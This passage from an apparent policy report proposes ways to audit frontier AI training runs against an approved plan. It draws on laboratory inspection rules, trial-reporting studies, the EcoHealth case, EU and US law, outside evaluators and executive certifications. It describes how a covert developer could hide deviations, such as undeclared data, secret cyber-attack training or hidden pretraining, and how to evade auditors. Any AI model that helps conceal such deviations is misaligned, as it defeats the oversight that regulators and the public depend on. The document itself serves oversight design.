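FDA inspectors may examine the laboratory and copy its records. If the laboratory refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. But inspectors have no general right to see what problems the quality assurance unit found. They can see when the unit inspected each study and ask management to certify that the unit followed up its findings. This limit probably makes the unit's staff more willing to write frankly, but it also keeps some of the best evidence of trouble from inspectors.

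The FDA can disqualify a whole laboratory if violations damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures wouldn't work. It may then presume that any study from the laboratory, including earlier ones, is unacceptable, and may require the company relying on a study to show that the problems didn't affect it.

The first version of the rules proved more burdensome than necessary. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) amended provisions including those on quality assurance and protocols, and substantially reduced the paperwork.

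### Tracing a number back to its source

Medicines inspectors expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Each requirement has a counterpart in a training run.

| Requirement | Meaning | A training record that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | It shows who did the work or made the change | A new learning rate entered through a shared administrator account |
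| Legible | Other people can read it for as long as the laboratory must keep it | A checkpoint that no available software can open |
| Contemporaneous | Someone made it at the time of the work | An amendment log written from memory after the run |
| Original | It is the first record or a verified copy | A table of token counts without the logs behind it |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | A cyber-attack rollout labelled as an approved programming task |

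In 1997, the FDA added a separate rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. It requires computer systems to keep an audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped log of every entry that someone creates, changes or deletes. A change must not hide the earlier value. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company usually runs the system that keeps the audit trail, so the trail is easier to falsify than a log whose digests the auditor already holds.

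Suppose a final report gives the average weight of rats on the highest dose after one year. The inspector asks for the individual weights and recalculates the average, then picks one rat and asks for the sheet where the technician wrote its weight. The inspector can then check the technician's initials against staff records, the date against the protocol, and the scales against their calibration log. At IBT, asking for the original sheets would have exposed the invented weights because no sheets existed for them.

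Tracing backwards from the report tests whether its numbers are accurate. The inspector should also test whether they are complete, by choosing a rat from the list of animals delivered to the laboratory and following it forward to the final report. This can reveal an animal that died and is missing from the results.

An auditor can trace records both backwards and forwards for the example plan's 15 trillion tokens. To trace backwards, the auditor starts with the total, asks for the counts from each step, picks a step, and follows its batch to files in the manifest. To trace forwards, the auditor picks a job from the cluster's scheduler and looks for it in the developer's account of the run. The auditor is more likely to find deviation D's hidden training by tracing forwards.

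### Sorting deviations by importance

Trials of medicines on people follow a separate set of standards, Good Clinical Practice. The International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, adopted the latest version, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. It requires the doctor in charge at each hospital to document every deviation from the protocol. If a deviation could significantly affect the participants or the reliability of the results, the doctor must also explain it and try to prevent a repeat. Doctors may depart from the protocol without waiting for approval if a participant is in immediate danger, much as a developer should always be free to pause a run.

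The guideline also recommends risk-based monitoring, in which the sponsor decides beforehand which data and procedures matter most and concentrates on those. Traditionally, monitors visited hospitals and compared reported figures with patients' files one by one. With the risk-based approach, statisticians can compare data from all the hospitals at a central office and send someone to any with strange results, such as blood pressure readings that hardly vary between patients. The sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance and looks for an underlying cause if the trial goes outside them.

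A training auditor could treat dozens of restarts after chip failures as routine and investigate only if their number was unusual for that cluster. But a single change to a grader's inputs, as in deviation E, would always count as important. Before training begins, the plan should define which deviations are important, because a developer that classifies them afterwards has an incentive to call them minor.

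### COMPare: checking published trials against their plans

Researchers usually register a clinical trial before it starts and list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they could choose outcomes after seeing the data, they could report whichever made the treatment look best. The reporting standard CONSORT therefore requires them to declare and explain, when they publish, any changes they made to the outcomes during the trial.

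Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether this happened. They compared each of the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or, if they couldn't find one from before the trial, with its registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. When an article failed the comparison, they sent the journal a letter for publication listing the discrepancies.

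| Journal | Trials | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published | Primary outcomes reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 44% |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 | 71% |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 | 96% |
| All | 67 | 58 | 23 | 76% |

The articles correctly reported only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The percentages for the BMJ and Annals come from very few trials, but the overall result fits earlier research. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

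The journals raised several objections. Editors at Annals argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong or unsuitable, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is fair, but CONSORT already permits changes if they are declared. The editors also said that the discrepancies they reviewed didn't alter the trials' conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues accept that most misreporting probably wouldn't reverse a result, but argue that tolerating it lets the harmful cases through.

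JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine said they lacked space to report every outcome, though their articles reported hundreds of unplanned ones. JAMA said that errors in a registry were the responsibility of the people who run it. The New England Journal said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The COMPare team spent between one and seven hours doing this for each trial, and few readers would spend that long.

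The team learned that two of the 756 discrepancies it had identified were its own mistakes. In both cases, the article had mentioned the outcome in different words. Others could find these mistakes because the team had published all its coding sheets. An auditor of a training run could similarly show the developer each alleged deviation, and the evidence for it, before reporting it.

In a second paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from the researchers behind 20 of the trials. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team defended its outcomes by saying it had set them before anyone analysed the data, although CONSORT counts any change made after the trial starts. That trial had different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol. A developer with several versions of its plan could likewise choose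 the one that best fitted the finished run, so the reviewer should hold the digest of a single version.

Journals had endorsed CONSORT and researchers had filed plans for years, yet most of these articles still departed from the plans without explanation. The comparison led Annals to start requiring authors to publish their original protocols and any changes alongside their results, as Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*.

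Every finished training run should get the same comparison before anyone starts replays or proofs. The developer's final report could give the planned value, the actual value and any amendment for each term of the plan. An auditor could then see within hours whether the developer had left out a promised safety test or added an environment. This would catch many honest and careless deviations, but a covert adversary would make its report agree with the plan.

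### EcoHealth Alliance and the missing notebooks

A reporting condition failed in the case of EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that studies emerging diseases. In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out experiments. The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from NIH's parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes what happened.

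In 2016, NIH asked whether the work fell under a government pause on funding research that might make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth thought this highly unlikely, but offered to stop and tell NIH if an engineered virus grew faster than certain benchmarks. NIH agreed that the pause didn't apply and set its own condition. If an engineered virus grew more than 1 log (ten times) better than the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's safety committee.

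The condition changed as NIH renewed the grant. NIH accidentally left it out in 2017, then restored it in 2018 with "wild type strains" as the comparison. The restored condition required immediate notice but no longer an automatic stop.

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due on 30 September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, after NIH told it in July that the report was overdue. NIH's reviewers concluded that one experiment in the report had possibly exceeded the growth limit, and HHS found no sign that EcoHealth had given notice. According to The Intercept (2023), NIH and prominent scientists have said that these experiments could not have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, because the viruses were too distantly related to the one that did.

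EcoHealth disputed the finding, saying that the result came from an experiment it had already described in its fourth-year report. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the two reports described different experiments. To settle the matter, NIH asked in November 2021 for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth replied that it had no copies and had forwarded the request. NIH asked again in January 2022, and EcoHealth said it had received nothing further from Wuhan. The grant's terms gave NIH the right to access both organisations' records, but NIH never received the notebooks.

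HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH had failed to follow up on the late report for nearly two years and had given limited guidance on complying with the growth condition. The auditors also reviewed 150 EcoHealth transactions worth about $2.6 million and identified $89,171 in costs that the rules didn't allow. EcoHealth said it had repaid the money but disputed the auditors' reading of some rules. It also disputed that the fifth-year report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth.

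EcoHealth began the report on NIH's website in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth finished uploading it then. They took no position on the science and relied on NIH's evaluation of it. The HHS Office of Inspector General still lists one of its 15 recommendations as open, that NIH define the process and timeline for immediate notification.

NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant in August 2022. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and in January 2025 debarred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) from the House Oversight Committee, whose subcommittee had investigated the case and pressed for action. The missing notebooks were not produced despite these severe penalties.

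A training plan might contain a similar trigger, such as a requirement to pause RL if the model becomes much better at cyber-attacks. The plan would have to name the test, the checkpoint to compare with, the size of the increase, the deadline in hours and the person to notify. The auditor could also run the test on stored checkpoints instead of relying on the developer's report. The website dispute is easier to prevent, because the reviewer's system can send a signed receipt with the digest of every file it receives.

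The notebooks show why a developer that hires an outside company to build RL environments, label data or grade rollouts should collect the company's original records as the work proceeds. A domestic regulator has more power over a domestic contractor than NIH had over an institute in China, but even a court can't recover records that a contractor has deleted.

### What carries over to a training run

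Most of these methods have a direct counterpart in AI, though some need changes.

| Laboratory practice | Counterpart in a training run | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol approved by the sponsor | Plan with digests and tolerances | The reviewer must be independent of whoever pays for the run |
| Signed changes | Amendment log | Software records every change, and people sign those outside a tolerance |
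| Study director | One named person responsible for the run | The role must cover every stage, including RL and merging |
| Quality assurance unit | Staff outside the training team who can read its logs | They need the skills and chips to replay segments |
| Master schedule | Register of all runs, including abandoned ones | The cluster's scheduler should fill it in automatically |
| Raw data and stored samples | Training transcript, rollouts, grader inputs and checkpoints | Auditors work from samples and digests |
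| Government inspection | Access to records, staff and clusters | Inspectors need technical training and secure places to work |

Naming one responsible person is the easiest practice to adopt. OpenAI's guidelines already make senior leaders answer for a run's safety case, but several people share that duty. Under a rule like GLP's, one person would know from the start that they had to sign a statement that the run followed its plan. The same person should approve every amendment before it goes to the reviewer, so no one can later claim that another team made the change.

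Independent quality staff would go further than OpenAI's current procedure, in which a member of the team writes the dissent. But these staff would still depend on the company for their pay. Rosner and Markowitz argue that the conflict between industry's interests and public health remained after the rules took effect. A quality unit can catch carelessness and make fraud harder, but it doesn't remove the need for an outside auditor.

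The exemption for exploratory studies would be risky for AI, because a developer could pass off undeclared pretraining as an experiment. A safer rule would require a short register entry for every experiment and full records for any that contributes weights, data or grades to a later model.

The volume of records is a much bigger obstacle. At one report per second, without stopping, a person would need about 48 years to read the example cluster's 1.5 billion status reports. So programs have to check the full set for gaps and contradictions, and people can then examine a random sample and anything the programs flag.

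Automation also makes it harder to say who did something. The training software may automatically lower the learning rate, skip a batch or restart from a checkpoint, and an AI agent may edit the code. Requiring a human signature for each event would provide little evidence of review, because people would soon approve them without looking. The log should instead identify the program or model that made the change, its version, and the person who authorised it to make that kind of change.

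An AI auditor can re-run part of the work, whereas a laboratory inspector can't repeat a measurement such as a rat's weight during a past study. But few people outside the developers have run training on this scale, so finding enough inspectors may be difficult. Laboratory regulators eased a similar burden by dividing the work. EPA (2014) describes a 1978 agreement under which the FDA inspected health-effects laboratories, while the EPA mainly inspected environmental laboratories and audited the data from both kinds of study. An AI regulator could divide its audits by skill. Accountants could reconcile the chip-hour ledger with invoices, and medicines inspectors could trace amendments and signatures, so that the few qualified engineers could concentrate on replaying training and reading graders' code.

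## Who can demand the records, and under what law

An auditor can't trace an amendment or replay a segment of training if the developer may lawfully refuse to hand over the records. As of December 2026, none of the European and American laws discussed here requires a regulator to approve a training plan or anyone to compare a finished run with an approved plan. Several let officials obtain records for other purposes, and some developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily.

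### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act requires these companies to keep technical documentation on each model, including how they trained it, where the data came from and how much compute they used. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the company complies with the Act. If this information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code.

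A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission can use these powers to obtain training records, but it has to tie each request to a duty in the Act, and following a training plan isn't one of those duties. It could ask for cluster logs to check a reported compute figure, but would find it harder to justify asking for the whole training transcript. Deviation A might not make the reported figure wrong, because the extra compute falls within the Commission's 30% margin.

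Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify it when they commit resources to pretraining. The Commission would then learn of a run in time to collect digests and install network taps, but it would need a new power to require either.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with published policies. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models to the state. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the publication requirement and as the public summary required under the EU's code of practice. The document defines risk tiers and describes how the company responds to incidents,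 but it contains far too little about any one run for an auditor to check that run against a plan.

SB 53 makes a developer liable for failing to follow its own framework, though it doesn't require an outside audit. If a developer promised in its framework that every frontier run would follow a filed plan, a deviation could violate state law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By the deterrence formula used earlier, even a 95% chance of detection would then deter only violations worth less than $19 million to the developer, unless it also feared for its reputation. For comparison, the example run costs $60–120 million.

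New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety policies and incident reports. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes them as safety audits. An auditor could complete such an audit by checking that a company follows its safety policies, without reading any training logs.

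Of two Californian bills on AI auditing, SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for both in September, when they were awaiting the governor's signature. In October, Crowell & Moring reported that California had enacted new laws creating a validation process for AI auditors. Such laws could provide competent auditors for a future training audit, but they don't entitle auditors to a developer's checkpoints.

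### Subpoenas and the FTC

Investigators can often demand far more than these laws require developers to file. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can order a company to produce documents, answer written questions and provide witnesses. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and disobeying the court is contempt. In September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring says state attorneys general, congressional committees and private plaintiffs are also investigating AI companies.

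The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so it might have a case if a developer falsely told customers that a training run had followed its approved plan. But an FTC inquiry is a poor substitute for a routine audit because it usually starts after someone suspects a problem, the company can contest the scope of each demand, and the public may never see the records.

### Records that nobody has to keep

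A subpoena can't recover a checkpoint that the developer has already deleted. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice agreed to keep their model documentation for ten years after release. Under SB 53, a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document must keep the full text for five years. Neither rule covers checkpoints, rollouts or the exact inputs to graders.

US companies generally have to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit or an investigation, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Before that point, a developer can delete checkpoints to save space, as Marin did.

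Keeping the records would be cheap compared with the run. The example's checkpoints, optimiser states, pretraining text and rollouts would fill about 5,400 terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate for their network device implies a price of roughly €18 per terabyte, so the hard drives would cost about €100,000. Even three copies would cost less than 1% of the run, excluding electricity, staff and replacement drives.

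The stronger objection is security, because every stored checkpoint is another copy of the weights that someone could steal. A developer can encrypt the copies and keep them off its network. A retention rule should require the developer to keep checkpoints for at least as long as it sells the model or builds new ones on it, since deviation D may be discovered only when someone examines a later model.

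### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had started doing so by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

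Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits to METR. Withholding the architecture would seriously hinder a training audit, because auditors need it to calculate compute and replay segments of the run. METR might still be able to compare chip-hours with declared jobs or read graders' inputs, but its task is to assess risk, and nobody has asked it to certify that a run matched a plan.

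Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may challenge these publicly. METR is at the third level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. It can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

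Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published. METR responded by proposing its own terms, including private interviews with staff and disclosure of any limits on access. OpenAI then reached agreements with four organisations in November. An audit report should list every record the auditor asked for and didn't get, because a clean result means little if the developer withheld the relevant logs.

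In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will inevitably leave some areas unexamined. Six people can't read everything, but an auditor of one run can draw a random sample, and six people could examine 59 grader inputs in a few days. Checking that the list they sampled from was complete would be harder, because it requires access to the whole company's chip records. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how developers build their models.

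### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

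Under that wording, an auditor might investigate why a closed training network had internet access. The wording would not cover extra tokens or an undeclared data source unless one of the company's controls was meant to prevent them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that refuses to show its auditor something breaks its commitment but does not break the law.

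The accord lets each company choose its auditor. This is a weak arrangement even if the auditor is honest, because a company may not rehire an auditor that asks for too much. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories depended on its customers in the same way. Anthropic sensibly requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic itself decides who meets those conditions.

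A regulator could instead assign auditors from a licensed pool and charge developers a standard fee. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. Auditors registered under laws like California's could form the pool. Lehane says OpenAI would prefer federal rules, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

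The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Standards written by a regulator would avoid some of that risk.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed new federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies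 or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could block training if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

This would be closer to plan approval than existing law is, because a regulator would see a written risk assessment before the run began. But the assessment may contain no data manifest, token count or list of environments. Without those, a regulator could have the power to stop a run but be unable to tell afterwards whether the developer had carried out the run described in the assessment.

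Amodei also suggests that developers wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. An auditor with the example's original cluster could use that time to replay even 420 random segments, though Amodei doesn't propose the wait for this purpose. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would still allow time for the memorisation tests and 57 replays. It also says it has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, which an outsider could check with the chip-hour ledger.

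OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It would base capability thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's internal log-perplexity figures, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability rose from 37% to 47%.

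Outsiders can't verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to a TechCrunch report cited by InfoCom. Pachocki's proposal also didn't specify who would verify that a developer had met the conditions for passing a limit, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

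An auditor with access could verify a score fairly easily. The developer would file digests of the test text and the checkpoint, and the auditor would run the checkpoint on the text, which takes only forward passes. The auditor would also have to search the training data for copies of the test text.

Pachocki accepts that comparing companies is harder. If two models predict the same file equally well overall, but one divides it into 20% more tokens, that model's loss would be 0.63 per token instead of 0.76. Measuring loss per byte would remove this difference, and an auditor could hold one secret test file for all developers. Even a verified score, like a loss forecast, would be weak evidence that a run followed its plan.

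### How much access is justified

Architecture, data mixtures and training methods are very valuable to competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers could accidentally carry ideas between them. But the same details can determine how risky a model is. CNA reports that a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Companies do sometimes disclose valuable information. OpenAI, for example, released its perplexity figures despite their value to competitors because it wanted shared safety measures.

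A company can give auditors limited access to its records. METR's staff already work on Anthropic's hardware, which reduces the risk of files leaving the company. An auditor could replay training on an isolated cluster and take away only the result, or send a search program to run where the data is stored. An auditor could also resolve the dispute over architecture by calculating a run's compute from the full specification in a supervised room and publishing only the total.

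Cost is a good reason to limit how often auditors replay training, but a weak reason to withhold records. Replaying 57 segments of the example run would cost millions of dollars, while showing an auditor the scheduler entries and grader inputs would mainly take staff time. A law could therefore require every developer to keep the full transcript and give auditors the records that are inexpensive to share for each frontier run. Auditors could demand replays of a few random segments, and of many more if they found a discrepancy in those records.

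## Sworn statements and reports from insiders

Even an auditor with full access sees only what the developer recorded. Staff may know what the records leave out, such as a dataset that someone copied by hand or a job that ran under a false name. The auditor can ask the people in charge to sign a sworn statement about what happened, and can make it safe for other staff to report what they know.

In a signed statement, a named person claims that the run followed its approved plan. The wording is fixed, so the developer can't later claim to have meant something narrower, and under the right law, lying in the statement is punishable. A covert adversary may sign anyway, so a signature is weaker evidence than a replay. But the requirement to sign can influence people long before the audit. A data lead who knows in March that she must sign in June has a reason to ask where an unfamiliar file came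 from.

### What the statement should say

None of the laws discussed here prescribes a conformity statement for a training run, so the outline below is only a proposal.

| Item | What the signer declares | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Digests of the plan, the amendment log and the final weights | Training lead |
| Origin | The starting weights, and every model that supplied weights, wrote training data or graded attempts | Training lead |
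| Compute | Tokens, FLOP and chip-hours for each kind of work, including abandoned branches | Training lead |
| RL | Every environment, every grader and every input a grader received | Training lead |
| Data | Every file the cluster read is in the manifest, and its content came from the source named there | Data lead |
| Records | Which logs, checkpoints and rollouts exist, and any that someone deleted or changed | Security lead |
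| Outside connections | Every network connection the run made and every copy of the weights that left the cluster | Security lead |
| Deviations | A full list, or the word "none" | Each lead, for their own part |
| Completeness | Nobody at the company, its subsidiaries or its contractors trained or altered this model outside the listed jobs | Chief executive |
| Staff concerns | How many reports about the run the company received, and what it did about each | Chief executive |

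The chief executive signs to attest that the statement is complete, because a training lead can't know whether another team trained a separate copy. The training lead should also sign the whole statement, as the closest equivalent of a laboratory's study director.

Every signer should attach a page explaining how they know what they declare. They should also promise to correct the statement within a set time, perhaps 14 days, if they learn it was wrong. In deviation E, for example, the training lead could honestly but wrongly declare that graders never saw the model's reasoning, and would have to report the error once someone found it.

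### How vague wording weakens it

Suppose the chief executive signs this sentence instead: "To the best of my knowledge, the run was conducted in material accordance with the approved plan." An executive who never asked about the RL stage could sign it truthfully despite deviation C. The training lead could decide that 0.5% of the compute wasn't material. "The run" could be read to exclude a later step in which someone merged in weights from a secret copy.

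A stronger version would be specific enough that the signer couldn't blame the wording if it proved false: "I compared every job on the company's clusters from 1 January to 30 June with the list in Annex B. No other job trained, merged or altered the weights with digest X."

Some allowance for ignorance is still fair, because no executive can personally check 1.5 billion status reports. The signer could state, "After making the inquiries listed in Annex C, I know of no other training." The auditor can then check whether the signer made those inquiries.

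Precision matters in court too, because a misleading answer that is literally true isn't perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer who was under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction. A training lead could similarly answer a question about undeclared data by describing only the declared data.

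### What happened when executives had to certify their accounts

The best-tested precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in them and any fraud involving managers.

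Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements also faces criminal penalties of up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if the executive does so wilfully.

Section 302 therefore contains the same knowledge qualifier that weakens the chief executive's sentence above. To compensate, it requires executives to certify the controls that are supposed to bring problems to their attention. Many companies also ask lower managers to sign for their own departments before the chief executive signs for the whole company. The proposed statement divides the work the same way.

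Studies of the effects have had mixed results. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company's executives signed on time, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures.

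*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that earnings manipulation through accounting estimates had been rising before the Act and fell after it, while manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target, rose. The Act also introduced outside audits of internal controls and a new regulator for auditors, so the study can't isolate the effect of signing. But it suggests that a developer whose statement covers only training might move forbidden work into something the statement doesn't mention, such as generating synthetic data with an unapproved model.

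In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), the median loss to fraud was $100,000 at organisations whose managers certified the accounts and $148,000 at those whose managers didn't. However, all 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses, so certification may simply be more common at well-run organisations.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906, and usually alongside ordinary fraud charges. At the hospital company HealthSouth, a former chief financial officer pleaded guilty to false certification in 2003. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of similar charges in 2005, although several former finance chiefs testified against him. The SEC brings civil cases more often. In 2016, a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC can sue executives who sign false certifications as well as those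 who fail to sign.

### Which lies are already illegal

Under a general federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years, even if they weren't under oath. The law would probably apply to a developer that lied to officials in the government's voluntary testing programme, but not normally to one that gave a false report only to its own safety committee or a private auditor. The simplest remedy is to have the signers send the statement to a federal agency, under penalty of perjury.

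California's SB 53 applies even when a developer has filed nothing, but it covers fewer subjects. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the ban also covers statements about how a company implements and complies with its published safety framework. Because the ban includes misleading statements, the film producer's trick of misleading without saying anything false might not work. But a false token count would break this law only if it concerned catastrophic risk or the framework.

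The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An executive who sincerely believed a false claim but did not try to check it might therefore fail the reasonableness requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

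That penalty applies to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The company pays the fine, so SB 53 doesn't expose the person who signed to prison terms like those in section 906, although a personal penalty could deter more than the fine.

### Who would notice each deviation

Staff can report only what they know about. The numbers in this table are guesses.

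| Deviation | Who would probably know | How many |
|---|---|---|
| A: 20% more tokens | The training team, cluster operators and anyone waiting for the chips | Dozens or more |
| B: Undeclared text | Whoever obtained the text and a few data engineers | Fewer than ten |
| C: Cyber-attack environments | The people who built or bought them and those who launched the jobs | Five to twenty |
| D: Trained starting weights | The team behind the earlier training and anyone who saw the first loss readings | Ten or more |
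| E: Graders see reasoning | Nobody, until someone reads the graders' inputs | None at first |

An engineer who glanced at the loss chart would notice Deviation D, unless someone had hidden the first few thousand steps. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives each token nearly the same probability, so its loss starts at about ln(128,000), or 11.8. A trained model's loss would start at about 2.

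A developer can reduce the number of potential witnesses by splitting the work so that few people see enough of it to understand it. If AI agents prepare the data and launch the jobs, even fewer people may witness a deviation.

### How often tips uncover fraud

In ACFE's 2026 survey, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, internal audits 15%, and external audits no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. In the US and Canada, tips uncovered 36% of frauds.

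These figures come from an online survey in which fraud examiners described the largest case they had recently investigated, so they don't give the chance that an insider will report a deviation. Only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. Examiners had to have finished their investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible, and frauds that nobody discovered don't appear. The survey also covers people who cheated their employers, whereas a deviation from a training plan may benefit the employer and its shareholders.

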